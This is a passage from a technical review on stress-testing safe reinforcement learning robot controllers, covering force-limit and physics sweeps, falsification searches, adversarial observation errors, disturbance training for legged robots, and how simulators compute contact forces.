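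If the changes had not interacted, roughly 5% of the 1,440 rollouts in the last row, or about 70, would still have succeeded. None did, so the changes probably made each other's effects worse. But because every controller scored zero, the test does not show whether a better policy could have succeeded. He and Deng reasonably treat the result as a limit of the task, the controller and the training conditions together. A tester could separate these by applying the changes in pairs or running a reference controller designed for the combined condition.

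### Telling force violations from timeouts

An insertion can miss out on compliant success because the arm pushed too hard or because the peg did not get deep enough in time. He and Deng's results allow a rough separation of the two, because they also report how many insertions reached the required depth regardless of force. Subtracting one rate from the other gives the following breakdown for the main test, which used conditions from the training range:

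| Controller | Completed within the limit | Completed over the limit | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| Policy without the limit as input | 82% | 13% | 5% |
| Fixed-gain controller | 50% | 20% | 30% |

Most of the policy's failures were therefore force violations, while the fixed-gain controller more often failed to finish. Some of the unfinished insertions may also have exceeded the force limit, so the policy's true violation rate is between 11% and 14%.

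Completion times cannot separate the two kinds of failure. He and Deng assigned the full 25 seconds to every rollout that was not a compliant success, even if the peg went in quickly but with too much force. This stops a controller with many early failures from looking fast, but it makes the average time depend on compliance as well as speed. The policy averaged 12.1 seconds and the fixed-gain controller averaged 18.2. Without the assigned times, the averages for compliant insertions are about 9.9 and 11.4 seconds, so most of the apparent difference in speed comes from failures.

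The same problem affects the result at a friction coefficient of 1.25. The average time was close to 25 seconds, but with 85% of rollouts non-compliant, it would have exceeded 21 seconds even if every peg had gone in quickly. He and Deng observe that the policy responds to high friction by slowing down instead of pushing harder, so some of these failures were probably timeouts. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by recording separately, for every rollout, whether the robot finished and whether it broke the limit.

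### Tightening the limit

A tester can also leave the physics alone and lower the limit. If the policy does not receive the limit as an input, this takes no new rollouts, because the robot would move in exactly the same way. The tester only has to compare each rollout's peak force with each limit of interest. If five rollouts peak at 6.8, 7.1, 7.4, 7.9 and 8.3 N, compliance is 20% at a limit of 7 N, 60% at 7.5 N and 80% at 8 N. (The rollouts have to continue after a violation, or the recorded peaks will be too low.)

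In this example, compliance rises with the limit even though the policy never adapts. When a policy receives the limit as an input, compliance could rise because the policy adapts, because the threshold is looser, or both. To find out which, the tester has to run new rollouts at each limit and check whether the robot's behaviour changes.

He and Deng did this at 11 limits from 6.5 to 9.0 N, with the friction coefficient fixed at 0.85 and a single gain range. For each newton added to the limit, the policy given the limit as an input raised its requested rate of advance by about 14% of the normal rate. All five seeds showed the same trend. The policy without that input requested nearly the same rate at every limit, so its compliance could rise only because the limit did.

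The difference mattered most at 6.5 N, where the policy that received the limit achieved 36.9% compliant success and the other only 3.1%. Both still completed their insertions, so the failures were force violations. Even 36.9% is low for a limit within the training range. Averaging over three limits in the friction sweep partly hid how much harder the tightest ones were.

A high overall score does not show that a policy responds to the limit. He and Deng trained another policy that received the permitted gain range instead of the force limit. It had the highest overall compliant success, 89.3%, although its rate of advance barely changed with the limit. It was simply cautious at every limit. (The differences in overall score between the learned policies were too small to rank them reliably.)

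Comparing separately trained policies can also mix the effect of the input with other differences from training. A more direct test is to give one frozen policy a false limit, for example by entering 9 N while scoring the rollout against 6.5 N. If compliance is the same as with the true limit, the input is not helping the policy comply.

He and Deng ran a similar test on the gain. They replaced the policy's gain requests with the middle of the permitted range and left its other outputs unchanged. In the hardest conditions, with limits of at most 7.5 N and friction of at least 0.85, compliant success fell by 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 26). In a second version, they always requested a gain of 1,550, the middle of the controller's full range, and the control software moved it to the nearest permitted value. This made little difference to success. One constant request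 therefore provided much of the apparent benefit of adjusting the gain during the insertion.

Outside the training range, the policy did well at looser limits and badly at tighter ones. From 9.25 to 10 N, compliant success was above 98%. At 5.5 N it was zero, although most insertions still reached the required depth. The policy slowed down further at these tight limits, but not enough to keep the force below them.

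He and Deng describe limits below about 6.25 N as infeasible for this task and controller. That may be right, but they did not test whether a different controller could comply. In one phase of the insertion, the arm makes a fixed probing motion, and the policy controls only the gain; it cannot slow down or correct the motion. If the force peaks in that phase, advancing more slowly in the others won't lower the peak. Recording when each peak occurs would show whether the policy or the fixed motion is responsible.

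### Changing the robot's body and the ground

Sweeps of physical parameters entered safe reinforcement learning fairly recently. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) wrote that they knew of no earlier work on how a mismatch between training and test physics affects whether a policy satisfies its constraints. They trained policies on ten tasks with a cart balancing a pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. Each policy satisfied its constraint on average in the training environment. They then froze the policies and changed physical parameters, such as the length of the pole. Violations generally grew as the parameters moved further from their training values.

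Their measure was the overshoot, $\max(0, J_c(\pi) - \kappa)$, the amount by which the average cost exceeds the cost limit. It is zero for every policy within the limit, so it would not change if a longer pole raised the average cost from 20% to 99% of the limit. The signed difference $\kappa - J_c(\pi)$ would fall from 80% to 1% of the limit, showing that the policy was close to exceeding it.

In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) ran a larger set of sweeps on five tasks with the same three kinds of robot. Each rollout lasted 1,000 steps, and the safety limit allowed violations in 100 of them. They trained with five random seeds per task and ran ten rollouts in every test condition.

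| Robot | Parameter | Training value | Range in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Pole length | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Two-legged walker | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Four-legged robot | Torso density | 1,000 | 500 to 1,500 |

A standard safe-learning method met the cost limit in 51% of the combinations of policy and test condition. This percentage depends heavily on the ranges of parameter values tested, which extend 25% either side of the training value for the pole and 67% for the walker's torso. The same policies would probably have done better over narrower ranges. The parameter value at which each policy first exceeds the limit is easier to compare between studies.

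Both teams used the Real-World RL Suite, a benchmark in which the safety coefficient, a number from 0 to 1, sets how strict the constraint is. Lowering the coefficient makes violations more likely, for example by narrowing the permitted range of joint angles. Mankowitz and colleagues set it to 0.3 for every task, and Queeney and colleagues chose values from 0.15 to 0.30. Neither team lowered it step by step for a trained policy. If the policy's inputs don't depend on the coefficient, a tester can apply progressively lower values afterwards to recorded angles, speeds and positions, as with peak forces.

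Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) varied the ground in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to walk towards a target under lunar gravity and bring its gripper to a given pose. During training, breaking a constraint reduced the reward the policy could still collect. They then ran the policy on hills at three levels of difficulty, with 5,000 rollouts of 10 seconds at each level. The hill-height setting increased from 0.1 m at the easiest level to 0.5 m at the hardest. The table shows the share of time the robot spent breaking each constraint.

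| Constraint | Easy | Average | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body speed at most 0.25 m/s | 11.7% | 13.8% | 15.1% |
| Leg joints within 0.4 radians of their default angles | 5.2% | 6.0% | 8.2% |
| Feet on the ground slide at no more than 0.2 m/s | 2.6% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Knee torque at most 35 newton-metres | 0.003% | 0.007% | 0.022% |

Harder hills increased the violations only slightly. But the policy already broke the speed constraint for more than a second per rollout on the easiest hills, so the boundary for that constraint in test conditions, if there is one, lies below the easiest level. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trace this to the task, whose furthest targets are 2.5 m ahead, exactly how far the robot can walk in 10 seconds at 0.25 m/s. The arm's reach shortens the walk somewhat, but the policy still earns more reward by arriving early. Testing nearer and further targets separately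 would show how much of the problem comes from distance and how much from the hills.

A share of time also differs from a violation rate. An average of 15% could mean every robot was too fast for 1.5 seconds, or 15% of the robots were too fast throughout. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues note that this measure also leaves out how far the robot exceeded the limit.

The policy had stricter constraints against falling, hitting the ground with anything but its feet, and landing with more than 150 N on a foot. It broke none of these in 5,000 rollouts on easy rough terrain. The robot struggled most in craters with 30-degree slopes, where the gripper's average position error rose to 13 cm, compared with about 3 cm on easy ground. The team reported only tracking errors for the craters, so the strict constraints remain untested where a fall seems most likely.

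### Mapping a boundary in several dimensions

With eight parameters and ten values of each, a full grid has 100 million combinations. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, presents a cheaper approach that first samples the whole space thinly and then concentrates on the region where results are mixed. Kim works for AgentAI, the company behind ROBOGATE, and so has a commercial interest in the results. The sampling tests used a scripted pick-and-place controller, not a learned policy. (Kim also ran seven learned models on a separate set of 68 scenarios, where all of them scored zero, but that result concerns differences between simulators.)

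The method defines the boundary as the conditions under which the robot completes half of its tasks. This boundary is not a safety limit. For a gripper arm, the eight parameters were friction; the object's mass, size, shape, centre of mass and position; the error in the arm's joint angles; and the number of obstacles.

The first stage ran 10,000 rollouts with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each continuous parameter's range into as many equal slices as there are rollouts and draws one value from each slice, so the samples cover the range evenly. The arm succeeded in 33% of the rollouts. The program then divided each continuous parameter's range into ten bins and kept the bins with a success rate between 30% and 70%. The second stage ran another 10,000 rollouts within the remaining ranges, with extra samples at low friction and high mass. A second arm, with a suction gripper, went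 through only the first stage. All 30,000 rollouts took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

Looking at one parameter at a time is a crude way to find a boundary that depends on several. In the peg example without tilt, the boundary is the curve where the friction coefficient times the wall force equals 9 N. Keeping the middle of each range gives a rectangle around part of this curve, but its corners can be far from the curve. With a coefficient of 0.65 and a wall force of 10 N, the peg needs a push of only 6.5 N, while with 0.85 and 14 N it needs 11.9 N. Rollouts at either corner provide little information about where the boundary is.

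Kim's figures suggest a similar problem. Only 31% of the second-stage samples fell in the zone with 30 to 70% success, although Kim expected about 40% from even sampling of the narrowed ranges. The extra data improved a statistical model that predicts failures. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a random failure as riskier than a random success, rose from 0.754 to 0.780. But the second model had twice as much data, and Kim did not compare it with one trained on an extra 10,000 evenly spread samples. The gain may therefore have little to do with the focus on the boundary.

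Kim then fitted a simpler model to friction $\mu$ and mass $m$ in kilograms:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.469 + 3.691\mu - 0.419m - 1.400\mu m,$$

where $p$ is the probability of success. At the boundary $p$ is 0.5, so the left side is zero. Solving for friction gives

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419m}{3.691 - 1.400m}.$$

A 0.1 kg object needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.43 for a 50% chance of success. For a 1 kg object, the formula gives 0.82 but Kim's text gives 0.62, so it is worth recalculating the boundary before using it.

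With a coefficient just above this line, almost half of the attempts still fail. For 95% success, the left side of the model has to be about 2.94 instead of zero. Even for the lightest object tested, 0.05 kg, this requires a coefficient of 1.22, and the tests went only up to 1.2. The model therefore predicts that the controller never reaches 95% success in the tested range, which a map of the 50% boundary does not show.

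The boundary for success can also mislead testers about safety. At low friction, most of the failures Kim reported were timeouts, because objects kept slipping from the gripper. Above a friction coefficient of about 0.77, collisions were the most common failure. Success rose with friction, so a tester who looked only at success would treat high friction as safe and put few samples there.

To map a safety boundary, a tester can keep the two stages but change where the second one samples. After the first stage, the tester fits a model that predicts a rollout's lowest margin from all the parameters together. In the second stage, the tester samples where the predicted margin is slightly above or below zero. For the peg, these samples would follow the curve at 9 N instead of filling a rectangle around it. A few samples should still go elsewhere, because the model may have missed a separate region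 of violations.

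## Searching for the smallest perturbation that causes a violation

Mapping a boundary in several dimensions can take thousands of rollouts. Falsification searches for only one run that breaks a stated requirement, and uses the result of each rollout to choose what to try next.

1. Propose a perturbation within the permitted range.
2. Simulate the policy under that perturbation.
3. Compute the rollout's lowest margin, or its robustness value if the requirement concerns timing.
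4. Use that number to choose the next perturbation, and repeat until the margin is negative or the simulations run out.

The margin shows which perturbations are closer to causing a violation, so it can guide the search. If one perturbation leaves a margin of 0.8 N and another leaves 0.3 N, neither breaks the limit, but the second is the better place to continue from. A yes/no verdict would not distinguish them. A common search method is CMA-ES, which draws a batch of candidates from a normal distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the best of them. CMA-ES needs no access to the internals of the simulator or policy.

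### Two versions of the problem

Write $\delta$ for a perturbation, $\|\delta\|$ for its size and $m(\delta)$ for the lowest margin under it. A tester who knows how large the perturbations can get in practice looks for the lowest margin within that bound:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} m(\delta).$$

A tester who doesn't know the range, or who wants to compare two policies, looks for the smallest perturbation that breaks the limit:

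$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(\delta) < 0.$$

Suppose the peg has a nominal friction coefficient of 0.60 and a wall force of 12 N, so the arm pushes with 7.2 N under a limit of 9 N. Typical errors are 0.03 in the coefficient and 0.6 N in the wall force, which is 5% of each. If $a$ and $b$ are the two changes, counted in typical errors, the push is

$$7.2\,(1 + 0.05a)(1 + 0.05b),$$

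and the size of the perturbation is $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$.

If the bound in the first problem is $\epsilon = 3$, the worst perturbation splits the change equally, with $a = b = 2.12$. The push is then 8.81 N and the lowest margin is +0.19 N, so the policy stays within the limit. Applying the whole change to friction would have left a margin of 0.72 N and made the policy look safer than it is.

For the second problem, the nearest violation lies just beyond $a = b = 2.36$, where the perturbation has size 3.34, the friction coefficient is 0.67, and the wall force is 13.4 N. If only friction varied, the coefficient would have to reach 0.75, five typical errors from nominal, to cause a violation.

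The second problem is harder to search because its two aims conflict. Shrinking the perturbation usually raises the margin. Minimising the sum of size and margin can select the wrong perturbation. For example, a perturbation of size 0.15 with a margin of −0.01 scores 0.14, while one of size 0.30 with a margin of −0.40 scores −0.10. The second has the lower score, but the tester wants the first because it causes a violation with a smaller perturbation.

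### Searching parameters and rollouts separately

Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, say that a policy tolerates a change in physical parameters if no rollout under that change violates the requirement, whatever the initial state or noise. They define the policy's tolerance as the set of all such changes. This set can have any shape, including separate pieces. Computing it is intractable when the policy is a neural network and the simulator is a black box, so they search instead for the smallest change that can cause a violation.

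The search has two layers. The upper layer proposes a parameter change, such as weaker steering. The lower layer keeps that change fixed, searches for the worst rollout under it, and returns the lowest robustness value it found. The upper layer uses this value and the size of the change to choose its next proposal. Without the lower layer, a harmful change could look harmless if its only test rollout had an easy start.

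They compared the two-layer search with a one-layer search that adds size and robustness value into a single score. Each method had 10,000 simulations per run, which the two-layer search divided into 100 parameter changes with 100 simulations each. The table shows the scaled size of the smallest change that caused a violation in three runs.

| Task | One layer | Two layers | Two layers, comparing trajectories |
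|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | None found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car in a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car between two lines | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Cruise control | Not supported | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The basic two-layer search found a smaller violation-causing perturbation wherever both methods ran. The comparison uses only the best of three runs, so the difference on the water tank could easily be chance, but the difference on the circle task is almost 30%.

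The upper layer also uses the similarity, shown in the last column, between the worst trajectory under a change and the worst one under nominal conditions. In the task between two lines, two changes of similar size had almost the same robustness values, 0.130 and 0.125, but similarities of 0.900 and 0.995. The search would favour the first, where the car's behaviour had changed more. Using similarity improved the search in four tasks and made it worse in two.

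The smallest perturbation that causes a violation can still be fairly large. One of those two changes, with a scaled size of 0.190, weakened the car's steering by 17% and its speed control by 18%. A violation at 0.156 therefore probably requires errors of more than 10%, which a routine calibration might catch.

The number of violations found is a poor measure of how well a search finds the smallest perturbation that causes one. On the water tank, the one-layer search found 300 violations and the basic two-layer search found 54, but the closest violation in each was almost the same distance from nominal. A search near the boundary runs many of its simulations on the safe side, where they produce no violations.

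An earlier version of the work, *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), compared CMA-ES with random sampling in the upper layer. Random sampling often found more violations, but those CMA-ES found were closer to nominal on average in nearly every task. For a conventional cruise controller with a small unsafe region, random sampling found one violation in three runs of 100 samples, while CMA-ES found at least one in every run.

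They also noticed that margins tended to fall smoothly for conventional controllers and abruptly for learned ones. An abrupt fall gives the search little warning of a nearby violation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the lower layer can also miss the worst rollout. The smallest perturbation found to cause a violation is therefore only an upper bound on the smallest one that exists.

### Errors in what the policy observes

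Errors in the observations can differ at every step of a rollout, whereas a parameter change usually stays constant, so a search over observation errors has far more freedom. Liu and colleagues compared four ways to choose these errors, all under the same cap $\epsilon$ on the error in each observed number. Random errors need no search. Action-changing errors change the policy's action as much as possible. Cost-maximising errors lead the policy to the action with the highest predicted future cost, and reward-maximising errors lead it to the one with the highest predicted future reward.

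For the cost-maximising kind, the policy receives the false observation

$$\tilde{s} = \arg\max_{\|s' - s\| \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[Q_c(s, a)\big],$$

where $s$ is the true state and $Q_c(s,a)$ is a neural network's estimate of the total future cost after action $a$. The policy acts on $\tilde{s}$, but the robot moves from $s$. Replacing $Q_c$ with the corresponding estimate for reward gives the reward-maximising kind.

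The team also tried an adaptive version of the action-changing errors, which applies them only where the predicted cost is high. The table shows mean costs for the six basic policies, trained with a cost limit of 5. The last column compares the reward without errors to the reward with reward-maximising errors.

| Task and size of error | No error | Adaptive action-changing | Cost-maximising | Reward-maximising | Reward |
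|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run, 0.05 | 0.16 | 3.7 | 184 | 184 | 561 → 625 |
| Drone-Run, 0.025 | 0.00 | 1.8 | 79 | 79 | 346 → 359 |
| Ant-Run, 0.025 | 1.30 | 2.5 | 66 | 121 | 703 → 714 |
| Car-Circle, 0.05 | 1.32 | 22 | 39 | 89 | 447 → 296 |
| Drone-Circle, 0.025 | 4.55 | 29 | 24 | 20 | 707 → 122 |
| Ant-Circle, 0.025 | 4.47 | 5.3 | 67 | 81 | 187 → 232 |

In most tasks, random errors and ordinary action-changing errors raised cost much less than the last two kinds did. On Car-Circle, the action-changing errors did less harm than random ones, even though earlier researchers had designed them to damage a policy's performance.

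In the Run tasks, an error that makes the robot hesitate or slow down lowers the reward, but it also keeps the robot further below the speed limit. An error that makes the robot underestimate its speed causes it to accelerate, so it earns more reward and breaks the limit. A tester who searches for the lowest reward may therefore find behaviour that is clumsy but safe.

Maximising reward finds violations because tempting policies, which earn more reward than the optimal safe policy, always exceed the cost limit. Any errors that raise an optimal policy's reward therefore also make it unsafe. This guarantee doesn't cover a trained policy that falls short of the optimum, because its reward can still rise somewhat without a violation.

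On Car-Run, reward rose by 11% under both the cost-maximising and the reward-maximising errors, while the mean cost reached about 37 times the limit. An operator monitoring only reward would have seen an improvement and missed the failure. On Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, however, reward fell by 34% and 83%, which an operator would probably notice. Because reward can rise or fall when the constraint is violated, detecting violations reliably requires measuring the constraint directly.

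### How much one wrong observation can cost

Liu and colleagues also derived a bound on the harm from a single wrong observation, with correct ones afterwards. Let $V_c(s)$ be the expected total future cost from state $s$, and $\tilde{V}_c(s)$ the same quantity when the policy misreads $s$ once. Then

$$\tilde{V}_c(s) \;\le\; V_c(s) + 2\,C_m\,\epsilon L\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} + p_s\right).$$

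$L$ measures how strongly the policy's action probabilities react to a change in its observation, $p_s$ is the highest probability with which any action leads directly to an unsafe state, $C_m$ is the maximum cost of a step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

With their values of $\epsilon = 0.025$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, and illustrative values of $L = 1$, $C_m = 1$ and $p_s = 0.1$, the bound on the added cost is

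$$2 \times 0.025 \times (199 + 0.1) \approx 9.96.$$

One slightly wrong reading could thus add twice the cost limit of 5. The number is so large because the derivation assumes the worst about the future. An error of this size shifts at most 2.5% of the policy's probability to other actions, but the bound allows for the possibility that those actions lead to the maximum cost at every later step. (As costs are never negative, a slightly more careful argument removes the factor of 2. The result, about 5, still equals the whole cost limit.)

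They interpret the $p_s$ term to mean that a safe policy should stay far from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but the bound barely supports it. With these numbers, moving from $p_s = 1$ to $p_s = 0$ lowers the bound only from 10.00 to 9.95. If $L$ is 20, the bound is about 199, which is roughly the highest possible discounted cost, so it is uninformative.

### Small disturbances in sequence

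The order and timing of disturbances can matter a lot for walking robots. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a second neural network learned to disturb the controller of a four-legged robot. The training penalised the network for every step the robot stayed up and rewarded it for tilting the robot, shaking it or overloading its joints.

The first target was a simple walking policy with no view of the ground. The learned disturbances could push the robot's body with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis, and they made it fall every time. Four standard push tests with the same maximum force caused no falls in 1,000 trials. Those tests used a constant push, random pushes every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions, and a 0.2-second impact, none of them timed to catch the robot off balance.

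People also found the weakness hard to exploit. The team gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, which controlled the pushes and some of the walking commands. Three succeeded. Their attempts took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average, while a learned opponent with similar restrictions took 1.4 seconds. Five minutes is short, but informal manual testing rarely involves 100 people.

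The second target was a much stronger controller, which had served in a winning entry in the US defence research agency's underground robotics competition. Here the disturbances were smaller and had to change gradually:

| Disturbance | Largest value |
|---|---|
| Commanded walking speed, forwards or sideways | 0.5 m/s |
| Commanded turning speed | 0.5 rad/s |
| Error in the robot's estimate of its orientation | 3 degrees |
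| Force on each foot | 15 N |

No single type of disturbance (commands, orientation errors or forces) made the robot fall in simulation, but any two types together did, so testing one type at a time would have missed these failures.

Shi and colleagues then tested commands and orientation errors on the physical robot. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance on flat ground, as it had in simulation. When they scaled the errors down to 2 degrees, it stayed up both in simulation and in the physical test. This doesn't show that 2 degrees is safe, because they had trained the sequence for 3 degrees, and a new search at 2 degrees might find another sequence that makes the robot lose its balance.

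The size of the error is realistic, since the robot's estimate of its orientation was off by almost 3 degrees at worst on flat indoor ground. The timing is less realistic, because a real estimator's errors are not chosen to match the walking commands. But they do tend to grow on slippery ground or after a push, when the robot is already at risk of falling.

The choice of objective again affected which failures the search found. When the team trained the disturbances to minimise the walking controller's reward, the robot no longer fell, because a fall ends the penalties for poor walking and a robot that keeps walking badly gets a lower total reward. Each search also tended to converge on one type of failure. By changing the reward used to train the disturbances, the team found two others: the body hitting a front leg, and a knee motor exceeding its torque limit.

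### Search tools for manipulation and other systems

In *Towards Building AI-CPS with NVIDIA Isaac Sim*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2023) applied falsification to robot arms. Their benchmark has eight simulated manipulation tasks, and its replication package includes peg insertion, ball pushing and cube stacking. For each trained controller, they ran 30 trials of at most 300 simulations each, searching for starting configurations from which the controller would fail.

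Dual annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a dead end, performed best overall of the three methods. Random search beat it by a single success on each of two tasks, peg insertion and ball pushing, with one of the controllers. Nelder–Mead, which moves a small cluster of candidates steadily downhill, did poorly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it got stuck at starts that were worse than their neighbours but still not failures. Their requirements concerned completing the task, so a failure might be a peg that gently stopped short. Testers can use the same search to find excessive force by replacing the requirement with a force margin.

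*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) presents results from eight tools in a yearly competition that uses simulated vehicles, engines and other controlled systems. In most cases, a tool had ten trials per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per trial.

Many requirements were easy to break. Random search needed an average of about eight simulations to push an engine above a speed limit. It never broke a harder requirement, that the gap between the last two cars in a line of five must regularly stay above a minimum for five seconds. Two guided tools, CRLFal and ForeSee, broke this requirement in eight of ten trials. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, needed an average of only 44 simulations when it succeeded.

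Another tool, GLLMPro, uses a large language model to propose the inputs. It made a simulated car exceed a speed limit on its first attempt in all ten trials, while random search failed in all ten. The language model could use the names of the signals, such as throttle and brake, which an ordinary optimiser treats as plain numbers. This public benchmark may also have been in the model's training data, so the result may not carry over to a new robot.

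The organisers re-simulate the submitted cases where their software supports the model. FalCAuN reported ten successes out of ten on the hard requirement for the five cars, but re-simulation did not confirm them. FalCAuN checks signals only at intervals, and the organisers attribute some of its discrepancies to what happens between those points. A tester should rerun every violation that a search reports and recompute its margin from the full record.

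Other researchers have recently tried to reduce the computation each simulation takes. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026) treat the search as a route-planning problem and extend partial simulations instead of running every candidate from the beginning. Their method outperformed the alternatives they tried on a simulated car that uses a neural network to avoid obstacles. In contact-rich tasks, testers have to restore the contact state correctly each time they resume a partial simulation.

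### Total cost can fall as a policy gets less safe

Liu and colleagues' searches used the policy's own network and its estimates of future cost or reward. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, asked whether a search could still find harmful errors without that access. They tested one policy in each of five simulated tasks, including four that Liu and colleagues had released.

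Mean cost rose in all five tasks at the largest error size shown for each. It went from 0.10 to 257 on CarRun, from 0.00 to 256 on DroneRun, and from 0.01 to 12 in a driving task that penalised speeding. Reward in the driving task hardly changed. On DroneRun, reward increased with the size of the error, from 829 to 964, but stayed below the 1,137 the policy earned without errors. Random noise did more harm than the targeted errors in 3 of the 15 combinations of task and error size.

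Total cost, the usual measure, can mislead on DroneCircle because it is the cost per step multiplied by the number of steps, and a crash ends the rollout. As the error size rose from 0.01 to 0.20, the average cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of rollouts that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. Mean total cost rose from 27 to 55 at an error size of 0.05, then fell to 43 at 0.10. A tester who looked only at total cost would conclude that the larger error was less dangerous. Early endings may also explain why the cost-maximising errors of Liu and colleagues had less effect on DroneCircle than the adaptive action-changing ones, while reward collapsed.

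To avoid this, a tester can report the cost per step and the share of runs that end early alongside the total. A tester can also assign a cost to the missing steps. Fan and colleagues did this with a small physical robot that drove around an indoor track in segments of 300 steps. Once the robot left the track, they counted every remaining step as a violation.

With targeted errors, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 segments, and the average cost was 65% of the maximum. It stayed on the track in all five segments with random noise of the same size, and the cost was 8%, about the same as with no errors. The errors were added after a neural network had compressed the camera image, so the result shows that the policy is sensitive to errors in its inputs. It doesn't show that bad lighting or a dirty lens would have the same effect.

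Some CarRun policies, trained with a different method, drove further below the speed threshold, which made them harder to push over it. They earned 7 to 15% less reward but had zero cost under targeted errors of up to 0.10. At 0.20 their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster policy.

### Improbable failures and failed searches

The probability of a violation found by a worst-case search depends on what produces the error, which the search does not model. A common objection is that such cases would almost never happen, and this is often right for errors that the search chooses afresh at every step. Suppose a violation requires a position error to point left for 20 steps in a row. If the error points left or right at random at each step, the chance is $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. But if the error comes from a knocked camera, it points the same way throughout, and about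 half of such knocks might cause the violation.

A violation within the measured range of friction or stiffness is harder to dismiss, because some robot may well operate there every day. Even a rare violation, occurring once in 100,000 insertions, would happen about every ten days on a line that makes 10,000 insertions a day. If someone deliberately alters the sensor data, it doesn't matter how rarely the error occurs naturally.

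Finding a perturbation that causes a violation proves that the violation can occur in the simulator, but doesn't show how often it would. The share of violations among the perturbations the search tries doesn't show this either, because the search favors perturbations likely to cause violations. To estimate the frequency, the tester needs rollouts with perturbations drawn from the distribution expected in use.

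A failed search proves even less, because it can miss violations that exist. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a fuel controller was robust throughout the given range after neither of their searches found a violation. They may be right, but the searches don't prove it. The four push tests on the walking robot also found nothing in 1,000 trials, even though the robot was easy to topple.

Statistical estimates can also miss violations. One tool in the competition, Part-X, estimates what fraction of possible inputs break a requirement. For the hard requirement on the five cars, its 95% confidence interval was zero to zero, although other tools had found confirmed violations. It gave the same interval for a second requirement, on the gaps between all the cars, even though Part-X itself had found violations in 9 of 10 trials. The violating regions were presumably too small for its samples to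 hit. No tool broke the requirement for a steam condenser with a neural-network controller, and these results cannot show whether a violation exists.

A tester can check whether a search is able to find violations by tightening the limit until one certainly exists, then running the same search with the same number of simulations. In the peg example with a bound of 3, the highest possible push is 8.81 N, so a limit of 8.7 N puts a violation just inside the range. If the search misses it, the failure to find one at 9 N is weak evidence that none exists. If the search finds it in nine out of ten attempts, the failure at 9 N is better evidence, but only against violations that are about as easy to find.

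## Checking that a simulated contact violation is physically credible

A falsification search selects for anything that raises the force, whether it is the policy's behaviour or an error in the simulated contact. A tester therefore has to check violations near a limit before counting them against the policy.

### How simulators compute contact forces

At every physics step, a simulator works out which bodies touch, computes the forces between them and moves them. A compliant contact model lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart as if a spring and a damper sat between them. For an overlap $x$, a stiffness $k$ and a damping coefficient $c$, the force is

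$$F = kx + c\,\dot{x},$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the speed at which the overlap grows.

A rigid contact model forbids overlap. If $g$ is the gap between two bodies and $f$ the force pushing them apart, the model requires

$$g \ge 0, \qquad f \ge 0, \qquad g f = 0,$$

so the bodies push on each other only while they touch. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the simulator's documentation, points out that adding friction makes this problem NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Simulators therefore solve it approximately.

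A rigid model gives no meaningful peak force for an impact, because the computed force depends on the simulation's time step. A 1 kg tool that is stopped from 60 mm/s loses 0.06 newton-seconds of momentum. If it stops within one step of 1 millisecond, the average force over that step is 60 N, and with a step of half a millisecond it is 120 N. The impulse, which is the force multiplied by its duration, is the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues include impulse among the quantities that a force limit can cover, and a tester can still check an impulse limit with a rigid model.

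MuJoCo uses a soft contact model because, its developers argue, all real materials deform. Each contact behaves roughly like a damped spring, but the user sets a time constant instead of a stiffness. *MuJoCo Integration*, a guide for the Newton physics engine, gives the default time constant as 0.02 seconds, with a damping ratio of 1, just enough to prevent oscillation. For a 1 kg body striking a surface, these defaults correspond to a stiffness of about 2.5 N/mm, much softer than the 20 N/mm fixture in the example suite. The stiffness also depends on the body's mass. According to Genesis' *Rigid constraint model*, that simulator follows the same convention so that light and heavy bodies respond consistently. A tester who has measured a fixture's stiffness in newtons per millimetre therefore has to convert it using the mass that strikes the fixture.

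In the standard friction model, the maximum force is the same in every sideways direction, so the permitted forces form a cone. Some solvers approximate this cone with a four-sided pyramid inside it. With a friction coefficient of 0.70 in the opening peg example, the pyramid would allow the full 8.4 N of friction along its axes but only 5.9 N diagonally. MuJoCo also offers the full cone, which avoids this difference.

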